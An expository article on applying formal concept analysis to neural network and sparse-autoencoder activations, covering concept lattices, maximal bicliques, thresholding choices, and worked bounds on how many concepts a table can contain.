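# Formal concept analysis of neural network activations: whether maximal bicliques give usable concepts, and how large the lattice grows

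## Neurons, inputs and formal concepts

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics for organising a table of objects and their properties. It lists every group of objects defined by a set of shared properties and orders the groups from general to specific. Some researchers use it to study neural networks. A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input the network receives, such as an image or a word in a sentence. The researchers treat inputs as the objects and active neurons as the properties, so the method yields groups of inputs together with the neurons that every input in the group activates.

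Groups of neurons are of interest because single neurons can be hard to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it is active on inputs that people regard as unrelated. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also polysemantic, although neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share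 neurons. There are probably other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including features that do not interfere with each other but lie along directions that involve several neurons.

Researchers disagree about how unrelated the inputs are. Olah and colleagues argued that their neuron was not detecting something subtle that cats and cars have in common, because images optimised to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Cammarata, who co-wrote that essay, reversed this view in 2026, arguing that the neuron detects a single shape that cats and cars share. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude that the two readings are compatible, since "polysemantic" only makes sense relative to a chosen list of human concepts.

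Either way, a person can learn little from that neuron alone about what the network has registered. Suppose a second neuron is active on cats and sofas. Only cats activate both neurons, so the pair is unambiguous even though each neuron is ambiguous by itself. Combinations of neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than single neurons. Specifying whether every neuron is on or off would go too far, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the set of inputs that fits such a complete description can be too small to be useful. A compromise is to require a few neurons to be active and ignore the rest. Formal concept analysis finds all the sets of inputs that can be defined this way, so nobody has to guess beforehand which neurons belong together.

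Formal concept analysis rests on lattice theory, the study of certain ordered structures, which Garrett Birkhoff and others developed in the 1930s. In *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, Wille (1982) complained that the theory was losing its connections to everything around it and proposed to interpret it "as concretely as possible". Wille started from a data table and interpreted its lattice as a hierarchy of concepts, each with the things it applies to and the properties those things share. Földiák showed in 2003 that patterns of active neurons can be ordered by inclusion, with smaller patterns standing for more general classes. In 2008, Endres and Földiák, two psychologists at St Andrews, applied formal concept analysis to recordings from monkey cortex in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, which added the stimuli to this ordering. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual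 Views of Neural Networks*, applied the same operations to the last hidden layer of image classifiers.

### From the table to the lattice

Formal concept analysis starts from an activation table, which has one row for each input and one column for each neuron. A cross marks each cell where the neuron is active on the input. Researchers call this table a formal context. Its density is the share of cells with a cross.

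Formal concepts are defined using two operations called derivation operators. For a set A of inputs, A′ is the set of neurons that are active on every input in A. For a set B of neurons, B′ is the set of inputs that activate every neuron in B. If A is empty, A′ is the set of all neurons, because A contains no input on which a neuron could be inactive. Likewise, if B is empty, B′ is the set of all inputs.

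The two operators fit together in a relation that mathematicians call a Galois connection:

A ⊆ B′ exactly when B ⊆ A′.

A set of inputs A lies in the common region of a set of neurons B exactly when every neuron in B is active on every input in A. The left side requires each input in A to activate all the neurons in B, and the right side requires each neuron in B to be active on all the inputs in A. Both conditions mean that the block of cells with rows A and columns B is completely filled.

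Adding inputs to A can only shrink A′, since the extra inputs may not activate all the neurons that the old ones shared, and adding neurons to B can only shrink B′. Applying the two operators in turn gives A″, the closure of A, which is the set of all inputs that activate every neuron shared by the inputs in A. It contains A, and it is the smallest set containing A that equals B′ for some set of neurons B. (If A lies inside some B′, then B is part of A′. The inputs in A″ activate every neuron in A′, including those in B, so A″ lies inside B′ too.) Taking the closure of A″ gives A″ again.

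A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, where the set of inputs A is called the extent and the set of neurons B is called the intent. B contains exactly the neurons that are active on every input in A, and A contains exactly the inputs that activate every neuron in B. Any set of inputs generates a formal concept, made up of the set's closure and the neurons its inputs share.

One concept lies below another if its extent is contained in the other's, or equivalently, if its intent contains the other's. Lower concepts are more specific, with fewer inputs and more neurons. Any two concepts have a meet, which is the largest concept below both. Its extent is the set of inputs the two extents share. This set is always closed because it consists of exactly the inputs that activate all the neurons in the two intents combined. Any two concepts also have a join, which is the smallest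 concept above both. Its intent is the set of neurons the two intents share, and its extent is the set of inputs that activate all of those neurons. An ordered set in which any two elements have a meet and a join is called a lattice, and the formal concepts of a table form its concept lattice.

### Four stimuli and three neurons

Endres and Földiák illustrate the definitions with a toy table of four pictures and three hypothetical neurons.

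| Input | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey face | × | × | |
| monkey hand | | × | |
| human face | × | | |
| spider | | | × |

Five of the twelve cells have a cross, so the density is about 0.42. Every extent is the common region of some set of neurons, and three neurons have only eight subsets, so one can find all the concepts by going through the subsets. The empty set gives all four pictures. Neuron n1 alone gives the two faces, n2 alone gives the two monkey pictures, and n3 alone gives the spider. The pair n1 and n2 gives the monkey face. The three remaining subsets all contain n3 and at least one other neuron, and no picture activates such a combination, so all three give the empty set. Eight subsets have produced six different extents:

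| Extent | Intent | What the pictures share |
|---|---|---|
| all four pictures | none | (top of the lattice) |
| monkey face, human face | n1 | faces |
| monkey face, monkey hand | n2 | monkeys |
| spider | n3 | spider |
| monkey face | n1, n2 | monkey face |
| none | n1, n2, n3 | (bottom of the lattice) |

The meet of the face concept and the monkey concept is the monkey-face concept, as one would want. Their intents have no neuron in common, and every input satisfies an empty set of requirements, so their join is the top of the lattice. It includes the spider, which is neither a face nor part of a monkey, so the extent of a join can be larger than the union of the original extents. The intent of a meet can likewise contain extra neurons. The face and spider concepts have no picture in common, so their meet is the bottom concept, whose intent includes n2 although neither original intent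 does.

No concept has the monkey hand as its only input. The hand activates only n2, which the monkey face also activates, so the closure of the monkey hand is the pair. The monkey face can be separated from the hand because it also activates n1. A person could separate the hand by requiring n2 to be active and n1 inactive, but the derivation operators use only crosses and do not treat an empty cell as a shared property. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that lattice operations only recombine the regions that the available neurons already mark out. If a neuron is active on both cats and cars and no other neuron is active on one without the other, the lattice will not separate them.

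Published diagrams of such lattices use two kinds of labels, which are easy to confuse. Under full labelling, each concept shows its whole extent and intent, so the face concept lists both faces, the two pictures that activate n1. Under reduced labelling, each input and each neuron appears only once, the input at the lowest concept that contains it and the neuron at the highest. Of the two faces, the face concept then shows only the human one, which activates only n1. Reduced labelling uses much less text in a large diagram.

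Recording from a fourth neuron will probably enlarge the lattice, but the old extents remain and keep their order, as Endres and Földiák note. This is because adding a column to the table does not remove any region that the first three neurons mark out.

### The same concepts in a graph

An activation table can also be drawn as a bipartite graph, with inputs on one side, neurons on the other, and a line between an input and a neuron wherever the table has a cross. No lines connect two inputs or two neurons. A biclique is a set of at least one input and at least one neuron in which every input is connected to every neuron. It is maximal if no other input or neuron can be added without leaving a line missing. *Accelerating Maximal Biclique Enumeration on GPUs* (Hsieh, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term this way and uses "common neighbours" for what the derivation operators return.

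A formal concept whose extent and intent are both non-empty is a maximal biclique in the graph that links each neuron to the inputs it is active on. It is a biclique because every neuron in the intent is active on every input in the extent. It is maximal because the intent already contains every neuron that is active on all those inputs, and the extent already contains every input on which all those neurons are active. Conversely, every maximal biclique is a formal concept. If it lacked a neuron that is active on all its inputs, or an input on which all its neurons are active, that neuron or input could be added, and the biclique would not be maximal.

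The toy table's graph has five lines and eight bicliques: each line by itself, the two faces with n1, the two monkey pictures with n2, and the monkey face with n1 and n2. Four of the single lines sit inside a larger biclique, but the line from the spider to n3 does not, because neither end has another neighbour. That leaves four maximal bicliques, which are the four concepts in the middle of the list above. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) warns that a maximal block, meaning one that cannot grow, need not be the largest in the table. The spider's biclique is an example, with one line where the other three have two each.

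The top and bottom concepts are the exceptions. In the toy example each has an empty side, so neither is a biclique. Apollonio and Franciosa (2015), in *On Computing the Galois Lattice of Bipartite Distance Hereditary Graphs*, add them to the lattice as two dummy elements. If a fourth neuron were active on all four pictures, it would be the top concept's intent, and that concept would be a maximal biclique without a dummy. Likewise, an input that activated every neuron would make the bottom concept a maximal biclique. There are therefore at most two more formal concepts than maximal bicliques, a negligible difference except in very small tables.

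Data miners call the same objects closed itemsets, and *Faster Algorithms for Constructing a Concept (Galois) Lattice* sets out the correspondence between the three vocabularies. Graph theorists mostly want to list the bicliques quickly, data miners often want only the frequent itemsets, and formal concept analysts care about how the concepts are ordered. But a theorem about how many of these objects there are, or an algorithm that lists them, carries over from one field to the others.

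The input-neuron graph differs from the circuits that Olah and colleagues study, in which edges run from neuron to neuron and represent the weights through which one excites or inhibits the next. A circuit can show how a network assembles a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Two neurons in the same intent may have no connection between them, since a biclique shows only that they are active together on certain inputs. Adding inputs to the sample also changes the input-neuron graph but not the weights, which are fixed after training.

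### Sparse autoencoders

The columns of the table can be the network's own neurons or, as in the most recent work, the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. These units are usually called features, but the term "SAE neurons" shows that they take the place of neurons in the table.

The encoder of an SAE takes the list of activations x from one layer of the model, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and adds constants to get one score for each SAE neuron. There are usually more SAE neurons than numbers in x. A gate then turns the scores into activations a, most of which are zero. A decoder, which has its own matrix and constants, uses a to compute an approximation x̂ of x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

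The gate has two common forms. A ReLU gate keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. This alone doesn't make activity rare, so training adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. A Top-K gate needs no penalty, because it keeps only the K highest scores on each input, drops any of those that are negative, and sets everything else to zero. With ReLU, whether a cell in the activation table gets a cross depends only on that neuron's own score, whereas with Top-K a neuron with a positive score gets no cross if K others scored higher, so each row has at most K crosses.

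The average number of crosses per row is the L0 of the SAE. Dividing it by the number of SAE neurons gives the density. An SAE with 4,000 neurons and an L0 of 40 has a density of 1%, much lower than that of the toy example.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo polysemanticity, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the resulting features as highly monosemantic, or having one meaning each. If every feature had only one meaning, there would be less reason to group them. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. Their introductory diagram shows one SAE neuron that is active on tigers and cars, and two others that are also active on every tiger. A concept lattice can organise this kind of many-to-many relation between neurons and inputs.

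The second network may also not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that SAE neurons are no sparser a set of features than the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Formal concept analysis can be used either way, because the table of crosses it needs can be built as readily from the model's own neurons as from an SAE's. Zhang and colleagues, however, ran their experiments on SAE neurons only.

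### Meaning and number

"Concept" is used here as a technical term for a block of crosses that cannot be enlarged, whether or not a person can recognise what the inputs have in common. In the toy example, the extents correspond to faces and monkeys because Endres and Földiák chose the crosses so that they would. For a real network, one has to inspect the extents to find out whether they match ideas that people can use. An extent without a familiar name may be noise or a regularity for which people have no word.

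The number of concepts is a separate question from whether they are meaningful. If we shuffle the names of the four pictures but leave the crosses in place, the lattice keeps its six concepts and its shape, but the extent that held the two faces may now hold the spider and the monkey hand. Endres and Földiák used this kind of shuffling as a check on their recordings. The number of concepts depends only on the pattern of crosses and can grow exponentially with the size of the table, while their meaning depends on which inputs are in which rows. A small lattice can therefore consist entirely of meaningless concepts, and a lattice full of sensible ones can be far too large to read. Both the number of concepts and their meaning also depend on how strong an activation has to be to be marked with a cross, which the toy example left out.

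## Turning activations into a yes-or-no table

Formal concept analysis needs a table in which each cell is either crossed or empty, but neurons produce numbers, so the analyst first has to decide which numbers count as active. Researchers call this conversion "scaling". In the simplest version, each neuron has one column and a threshold δ, and a cell gets a cross if the activation is above δ.

Hirth and Hanika (2022) used dichotomic scaling in *Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks*, the first version of their paper on image classifiers. This scaling gives every neuron a second, negated column, with a cross wherever the activation is at or below δ. In the toy table of four pictures, the negated columns separate the monkey hand from the monkey face, because of the two, only the hand has the property "n1 inactive". In general, any input whose row differs from all the others gets its own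 concept.

Negated columns make the lattice larger. The toy table goes from six concepts to eleven, and one of the new extents pairs the human face with the spider because neither activates the monkey neuron n2. In Hirth and Hanika's fruit classifiers, adding them multiplied the number of concepts by about twenty. Negated columns are even less suitable for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If an SAE has 4,000 neurons and 40 are active on each input, any two inputs share at least 3,920 inactive neurons, however unrelated the inputs are.

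A single threshold also treats barely active and strongly active neurons alike. Multi-level scaling, also called ordinal scaling, gives each neuron several columns with rising thresholds. An input that passes the highest threshold gets a cross in all of that neuron's columns, so inputs with strong responses sit lower in the lattice than inputs with weak ones. Adding levels to an existing threshold, like adding neurons, can enlarge the lattice but never shrink it.

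### Spike trains and SAE neurons

Choosing a threshold was especially hard for the recordings from monkey cortex. The monkey saw each picture one to fifteen times, for 55 milliseconds each time, with no pause between pictures. Neuroscientists usually count a neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) in a fixed time window after each picture and apply a threshold to the count. Here the responses to successive pictures overlap, so neither the right window nor the right threshold is obvious.

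Endres and Földiák therefore used Bayesian thresholding, which averages over windows and thresholds instead of choosing one of each. Endres, Földiák and Priss (2010) give the fullest account in *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*. In each window, a threshold divides the possible spike counts into a lower and an upper bin. Each bin has its own set of probabilities for which picture the monkey was seeing, and the method starts with no preference for any picture. A threshold gets more weight if knowing the bin helps to predict the picture. Averaging over all windows, thresholds and picture probabilities gives the probability that a response belongs in the upper bin. The cell gets a cross if this probability is above 0.5, the cutoff that minimizes the chance of misclassifying a response.

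The same calculation without a boundary gives the probability that the spike counts carry no information about the pictures. The researchers dropped a neuron if that probability exceeded one in a million, or if the timing of the counting window was uncertain by more than 20 milliseconds.

Endres and Földiák also checked how much their results depended on the threshold. They could raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 without losing any of the structures they had described, although some pictures moved up the lattice. A picture that loses a cross in the table has fewer attributes, so it drops out of the more specific concepts. Endres and colleagues later gave three face-selective neurons separate columns for thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the ordering from general to particular faces remained. Both checks concern structures the researchers had already picked out as interesting, so they are weaker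 evidence about the rest of the lattice.

For SAE neurons, the gate has already set most activations to exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its activation is positive. How full the table is still depends on the sparsity penalty λ or the number K, which is chosen by whoever trains the SAE. A researcher who picks an existing SAE therefore also picks how full the table will be. On one set of words and word fragments from the same language model, the average number of active neurons ranged from 18 to 694 across Zhang and colleagues' ReLU SAEs and from 20 to 640 across their Top-K SAEs.

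A Top-K neuron can lose its cross while its own score stays the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, K is 2 and the first of three neurons scores 1 on every input. That neuron gets a cross on an input where the other two score 4 and 0, but not on one where both score 2.

### How much of the network survives the threshold

Hirth and Hanika tested what the conversion to crosses loses. They used Fruits-360, a set of images of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, and trained one network design with four activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's weighted input into its activation. A linear function leaves the input as it is, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through, and Tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. They varied the size of the last hidden layer from 16 to 512 units, in powers of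 two, and trained ten models for each combination of activation function and layer size.

Their test needs a second table, with a row for each class instead of each image. The network scores a class by multiplying each activation in the last hidden layer by a weight and adding up the results. The class gets a cross for each neuron whose weight is above a threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier then assigns each of the 22,688 test images to the class whose row is most similar to the image's row. Fidelity is the share of images on which this classifier gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

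With both thresholds at zero, the average fidelity of the binary tables was as follows:

| Activation function | 16 units | 64 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| ReLU | 79.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Swish | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Linear | 55.5% | 68.3% | 81.5% |

The same test on the original numbers gave more than 98% in every setting, so nearly all of the loss comes from the threshold. Hirth and Hanika also tried using means, medians, separate medians for each neuron, and values fitted to the distribution as thresholds, but a threshold of zero gave the best fidelity.

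Tanh does well because its activations separate most clearly into positive and negative values, so few of them lie near the cut. An even split alone is not enough, since zero also divides the activations of the linear networks almost exactly in half, and these have the lowest fidelity in the table. Using Tanh reduces accuracy only slightly on this task. With 16 units, the Tanh networks classified 90.5% of images correctly, against 93.7% for ReLU, and with 32 units or more the two were about equal.

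Most networks that people want to interpret were not trained with Tanh, however. Hirth and Hanika ran the same test on 24 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, using 100,000 test images. All of these networks use ReLU or Swish, and the results range from nearly perfect to useless:

| Network | Activation function | Fidelity, original numbers | Fidelity, binary table |
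|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

ReLU activations are never negative, so a cut at zero separates silent neurons from all others and treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 100. Hirth and Hanika suspect that this cut is the problem, because it leaves few crosses in the negated columns. If almost every neuron is slightly active on almost every image, the image rows are all nearly full. The nearest class is then whichever has the most crosses, no matter what the image shows.

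That can't be true of every ReLU network, since the fruit classifiers with ReLU had roughly as many zeros as positive values. The design of the last layers probably matters too. The ResNets average each neuron over all positions in the image, so the result is zero only if the neuron was zero at every position, whereas VGG16 ends in fully connected layers. But nearly full rows may not be the whole explanation, because a separate median for each neuron would have evened them out. Hirth and Hanika report that a threshold of zero also worked best in their ImageNet experiments.

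Every ImageNet class has a unique row, even in the networks with a fidelity of 0.000. The class rows come from the output weights, which are positive about as often as negative whatever the activations look like. With some two thousand neurons, there are so many possible patterns that two classes are unlikely to share one. Unique class rows mean that a perfect classifier could exist in principle, but the rows of actual images may still be far from them. With few neurons, classes can share a row. In two fruit classifiers with only 16 units in the last hidden layer, one did not distinguish cherries from plums and the other did not distinguish two varieties of apple, although fidelity stayed above 99%.

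Hirth and Hanika also trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, to imitate five fruit classifiers with Tanh units. For one of these, a version of VGG16 retrained on fruit, the tree agreed with the network on only 1.8% of images using the original activations, but on 97.7% using the binary table. For the other four networks, agreement was at most 1.8% before thresholding and between 87.9% and 98.8% after it.

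The binary table can't contain more information than the activations, since a threshold can only discard it. A tree trained on the images' activations could have chosen zero as its cut in every column and done just as well. One possible explanation for the difference is that the trees learned from the class rows. Weights and activations are on different scales, so cuts that suit the weights would fail on the activations, while a cross means the same thing in both tables.

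High fidelity shows that the crosses preserve the network's decisions, but not that any column or combination of columns matches an idea a person has. The nearest-neighbour test compares whole rows, so it would give the same result even if nobody could name what any column stood for. Hirth and Hanika need background knowledge about the fruits, such as their colour and shape, to describe neurons in human terms. The test also tolerates errors that formal concept analysis does not, because an image with a few wrong crosses usually still has the same nearest class.

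### One wrong cell

An activation close to the threshold can end up on either side of it, and a single changed cell is enough to alter the lattice. The toy table, without negated columns, shows how:

| Change | Extents that disappear | Extents that appear | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | none | none | 6 |
| monkey face loses n1 | both faces; monkey face alone | human face alone | 5 |
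| monkey hand gains n3 | spider alone | monkey hand and spider; monkey hand alone | 7 |

In the second row of the table, one missing cross removes the face concept, although n1 still responds to the human face. In the last row, one false cross groups the monkey hand with the spider.

A missing cross can also split a concept. Suppose twenty pictures all activate the same three neurons, and no other picture activates any of them. They form one concept. If one picture fails to activate the third neuron, there are two concepts, one with all twenty pictures and two neurons, and the other with nineteen pictures and all three neurons. A second missing cross, in a different row and column, makes four. A person would probably still see one group with a couple of errors, but the definition of a formal concept requires every picture in it to activate every neuron in it.

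A large table has many cells that could be wrong, and Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016) warn in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* that even a little noise can sharply increase the number of concepts. They flipped cells at random in five tables, including a sample of 500 mushrooms with 14 properties, to test whether various scores could distinguish the original concepts from the spurious ones. Zhang and colleagues instead relaxed the definition, so that a neuron covers a human concept if it is active on at least 70% of that concept's inputs.

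### Which inputs go into the table

The lattice also depends on which inputs the researchers include. If they leave out the monkey hand, every picture in the toy table that activates n2 also activates n1. The concept for monkeys disappears, and n2 looks like a neuron for monkey faces, even though it would still activate on the monkey hand.

For the cortex recordings, the researchers had 1,704 images, including human and monkey heads and bodies, other animals, fruit, landscapes and cartoons. They had tested each neuron on only 600 or 1,200 of these. In the table, a neuron that hadn't been tested on an image would look as if it hadn't responded to it, so they needed sets of neurons and images in which every neuron had been tested on every image. They point out that formal concept analysis can also find these sets, if a cross means "tested" instead of "active". The tables they analysed were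 small as a result. One had 13 neurons and 364 images, and another had 12 neurons and 600 images.

Zhang and colleagues used far more inputs, but of a narrow kind. They took 168,964 tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads, from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, keeping only tokens made of English letters, with or without a space in front. Before each token they placed two lines of examples stating the first letter of some other word, and they recorded the model's activations at the token itself. These inputs suit a study of spelling, but an SAE neuron that responds to, say, sarcasm in a long conversation is unlikely to do so here, and any extent it has will reflect how it reacts to isolated words in a spelling exercise.

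Stability measures how much a concept depends on particular inputs. Kuznetsov and Makhalova define it as the share of subsets of the extent whose shared neurons are exactly the intent. The face concept in the toy table has four subsets: both faces, each face alone and the empty set. The pair and the human face alone share only n1, but the other two subsets do not, so the concept's stability is 0.5. With ten human faces instead of one, all activating only n1, the stability would be above 0.99, because all but 2 of the 2,048 subsets would share only n1. Many similar pictures can therefore make a concept very stable. *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) recommends stability as a rule of thumb for choosing concepts, but notes that stable concepts still depend on the dataset and that unstable ones can contain important information.

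## How many concepts a table can contain

No two concepts in a table share an intent or an extent, because each determines the other. A table with m neurons and n inputs has 2^m possible intents and 2^n possible extents, so the number of concepts can't exceed the smaller of these two figures. The toy table has three neurons and four pictures, so its ceiling is 8, and it has six concepts. Zhang and colleagues give the ceiling for an SAE with d neurons as 2^d, which has 1,234 digits when d is 4,096. How close a real table comes to its ceiling depends on where the crosses are.

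### The contranominal table

Some tables do reach the ceiling. Take as many inputs as neurons and fill every cell except those on the diagonal, so that each input activates all the neurons but one, and a different neuron is missing each time. This is the contranominal table, here with three neurons:

| Input | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | | × | × |
| input 2 | × | | × |
| input 3 | × | × | |

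If each input activates all neurons but one, and each neuron is missing from some input, then every set B of neurons is an intent. B′ consists of the inputs whose missing neuron lies outside B. These inputs share every neuron in B and no others, because each neuron outside B is missing from one of them. Three neurons therefore give 8 concepts and 20 give 1,048,576. *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales* (2021) gives the general count, 2^k concepts for k neurons.

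If input 3 also activates n3, which adds one cross to the table, then n3 is active on all three inputs and belongs to every intent. The intents can then differ only in n1 and n2, so the number of concepts falls from eight to four. *An axiomatic framework from splitting and merging in MAT-labeled graphs* (2026) uses the same extra cross to show that a lattice shrinks when the table's columns stop being independent.

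The corresponding limit on the number of maximal bicliques goes back to Erich Prisner. *Maximal Biclique Enumeration with Improved Worst-Case Time Complexity Guarantee* (Wang, Yu and Long, 2026) gives it as (√2)^v − 2 for a bipartite graph with v vertices. The contranominal table reaches this limit. With k inputs and k neurons, its graph has 2k vertices, so the limit is (√2)^(2k) − 2 = 2^k − 2. This is two fewer than the table's 2^k concepts because the top and bottom concepts each have an empty side in this table and so are not counted as bicliques.

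A contranominal table with 20 neurons has a density of 95%, whereas the table of an SAE is nearly empty. But a large sparse table can still contain a small contranominal one.

### Adding neurons one at a time

Adding a neuron N to a table preserves all its old extents. Each old extent E produces at most one new extent, made up of the inputs in E that activate N, so the number of concepts at most doubles. A table with no neurons has one concept, which contains all the inputs, so a table with m neurons has at most 2^m concepts.

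The increase is often smaller. A neuron that is active on every input adds no concepts, and neither does an exact copy of an existing neuron. If every input that activates n1 also activates n2, the two neurons allow three choices instead of four, because requiring n1 already includes requiring n2. Similarly, adding a row for a new input keeps all the old intents and at most doubles their number.

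Scaling makes some columns depend on others, which lowers the maximum number of concepts. With negated columns, an analyst can require a neuron to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. No input satisfies a requirement that a neuron be both on and off, so all such contradictions together add at most one concept. The maximum for m neurons with their negated columns is therefore 3^m + 1. For 16 neurons that is about 43 million, compared with 4.3 billion for 32 unrelated columns. A neuron with t rising thresholds gives t + 1 choices, so m such neurons allow at most (t + 1)^m concepts.

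### What makes a lattice large

Since extra rows and columns never reduce the number of concepts, a table has at least 2^k of them if k of its inputs and k of its neurons form a contranominal table. The rows and columns need not be next to each other. According to *Some Notes on Polyadic Concept Analysis* (2022), Albano and Chornomaz showed that such sub-tables are also the only possible cause of a very large lattice. *Rich subcontexts* (2017) quotes their theorem. If a table with n inputs has no contranominal sub-table of size c, it has at most

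C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,c−1)

concepts, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Some tables have exactly that many. For a fixed c the sum grows like a power of n instead of exponentially. With 131 inputs and no contranominal sub-table of size 3, for instance, there can be at most 1 + 131 + 8,515 = 8,647 concepts.

Albano and Chornomaz proved this with an operation they call doubling, but a shorter proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard result in combinatorics. By the lemma, if a collection of subsets of n things has more members than the sum above, then there are c things such that every selection from them is their overlap with some member of the collection. When the collection is the set of extents, the things are inputs, and each of these c inputs is missing from some extent that contains the other c − 1. That extent's intent must include a neuron that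 is inactive on the missing input, and this neuron is active on the other c − 1. One such neuron for each of the c inputs gives a contranominal sub-table of size c.

The theorem also holds with inputs and neurons swapped, but it uses the size of only one side. *Rich subcontexts* asks what the maximum number of concepts is when both sides are limited, and conjectures that the tables with the most concepts always contain a contranominal sub-table of size c − 1, just below the forbidden size.

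### A ceiling for sparse rows

SAE tables have many columns but few crosses in each row, which lowers the maximum number of concepts far below 2^m. Suppose no input activates more than k neurons. If a concept's extent contains an input, its intent is a subset of the neurons that input activates, so each of the n inputs allows at most 2^k intents. Only the bottom concept can have an empty extent, so there are at most n × 2^k + 1 concepts.

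The number of neurons has dropped out of the formula. A Top-K SAE has at most K crosses in each row, so k can be set to K. For the 168,964 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the ceilings are:

| K | Ceiling on the number of concepts |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 40 | 1.9 × 10^17 |
| 640 | 8 × 10^197 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates. No table with k of 1 or more can reach n × 2^k + 1. An intent that is not the complete row of some input must be shared by at least two inputs, so the formula counts it at least twice. Removing the duplicates roughly halves the bound. A table could come near the halved bound only if nearly every combination of neurons in nearly every row were exactly what some group of inputs has in common.

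A Top-K table can still contain small subtables where this happens. Each row of a contranominal table of size 21 has 20 crosses, which K = 20 allows. 21 tokens arranged this way would produce more than two million concepts.

For ReLU SAEs, L0 is only the average number of active neurons, so using it in the formula can give a ceiling that is too low. A safe ceiling is the sum, over all rows, of 2 to the power of the number of crosses in the row. The fullest rows dominate that sum. An SAE with an L0 of 18 may have some tokens that activate 60 neurons, and each of those tokens adds 2^60, or about 10^18, to the ceiling.

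### The average for a random table

A different approach is to ask how many concepts a table has on average if chance decides every cell. Suppose the table has n rows and m columns, and each cell gets a cross with probability p, independently of the others. Pick a set A of a inputs and a set B of b neurons. The pair is a formal concept if three things happen:

- All the cells in the block are filled, which has probability p^(ab).
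- None of the other m − b neurons is active on all of A. Each is active on all of A with probability p^a, so this has probability (1 − p^a)^(m−b).
- None of the other n − a inputs activates all of B, which has probability (1 − p^b)^(n−a).

These conditions concern different cells, so their probabilities multiply. There are C(n,a) ways to choose A and C(m,b) ways to choose B. The average number of concepts is therefore the sum, over all a from 0 to n and all b from 0 to m, of

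C(n,a) × C(m,b) × p^(ab) × (1 − p^a)^(m−b) × (1 − p^b)^(n−a),

where 0 to the power 0 counts as 1.

A table with two rows, two columns and p = 1/2 is small enough to check by hand. The nonzero terms are:

| Inputs (a) | Neurons (b) | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 8/16 |
| 1 | 2 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 0 | 9/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/16 |

They add up to 39/16, or about 2.4. Counting the concepts in each of the 16 possible tables gives the same average. The empty table has two concepts, the four tables with one cross have three each, the two diagonal tables have four each, the other four tables with two crosses and the four with three crosses have two each, and the full table has one, for a total of 39.

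*On formal concepts of random formal contexts* (Sakurai, 2021) uses this argument for a slightly different model, in which each of N elements is also randomly assigned to be a row or a column. With all probabilities at one half, Sakurai proved that the average number of concepts exceeds N^(log N) for large enough N. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of N but far more slowly than 2^N. The proof uses only the term of the sum for blocks with about log₂ N rows and as many columns. That term alone guarantees the result only for N above roughly ten billion, so the exact formula is more useful than the theorem for tables of practical size.

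### The effect of density

Endres and Földiák illustrated the effect of density with three made-up codes for ten stimuli and ten neurons. Each stimulus activated one neuron in the local code, two in the sparse code, and five in the dense code. The codes were otherwise random, except that no two stimuli could activate the same set of neurons.

The local code has 12 concepts, one for each stimulus plus the top and the bottom. No two stimuli share a neuron, so there are no other concepts. In the sparse code, two stimuli with randomly chosen pairs of neurons have a 38% chance of sharing at least one neuron. Every intent except the bottom one has at most two neurons, so the lattice can have at most 22 concepts. In the dense code, two random stimuli share a neuron with a probability of more than 99%. These overlaps, and the overlaps among them, produce many concepts that are neither the most specific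 concept of any stimulus nor the most general concept of any neuron. The lattice also has longer chains from top to bottom.

The random-table formula puts rough numbers on this, although it lets the number of crosses vary from row to row:

| Density of a 10 × 10 table | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 41 |

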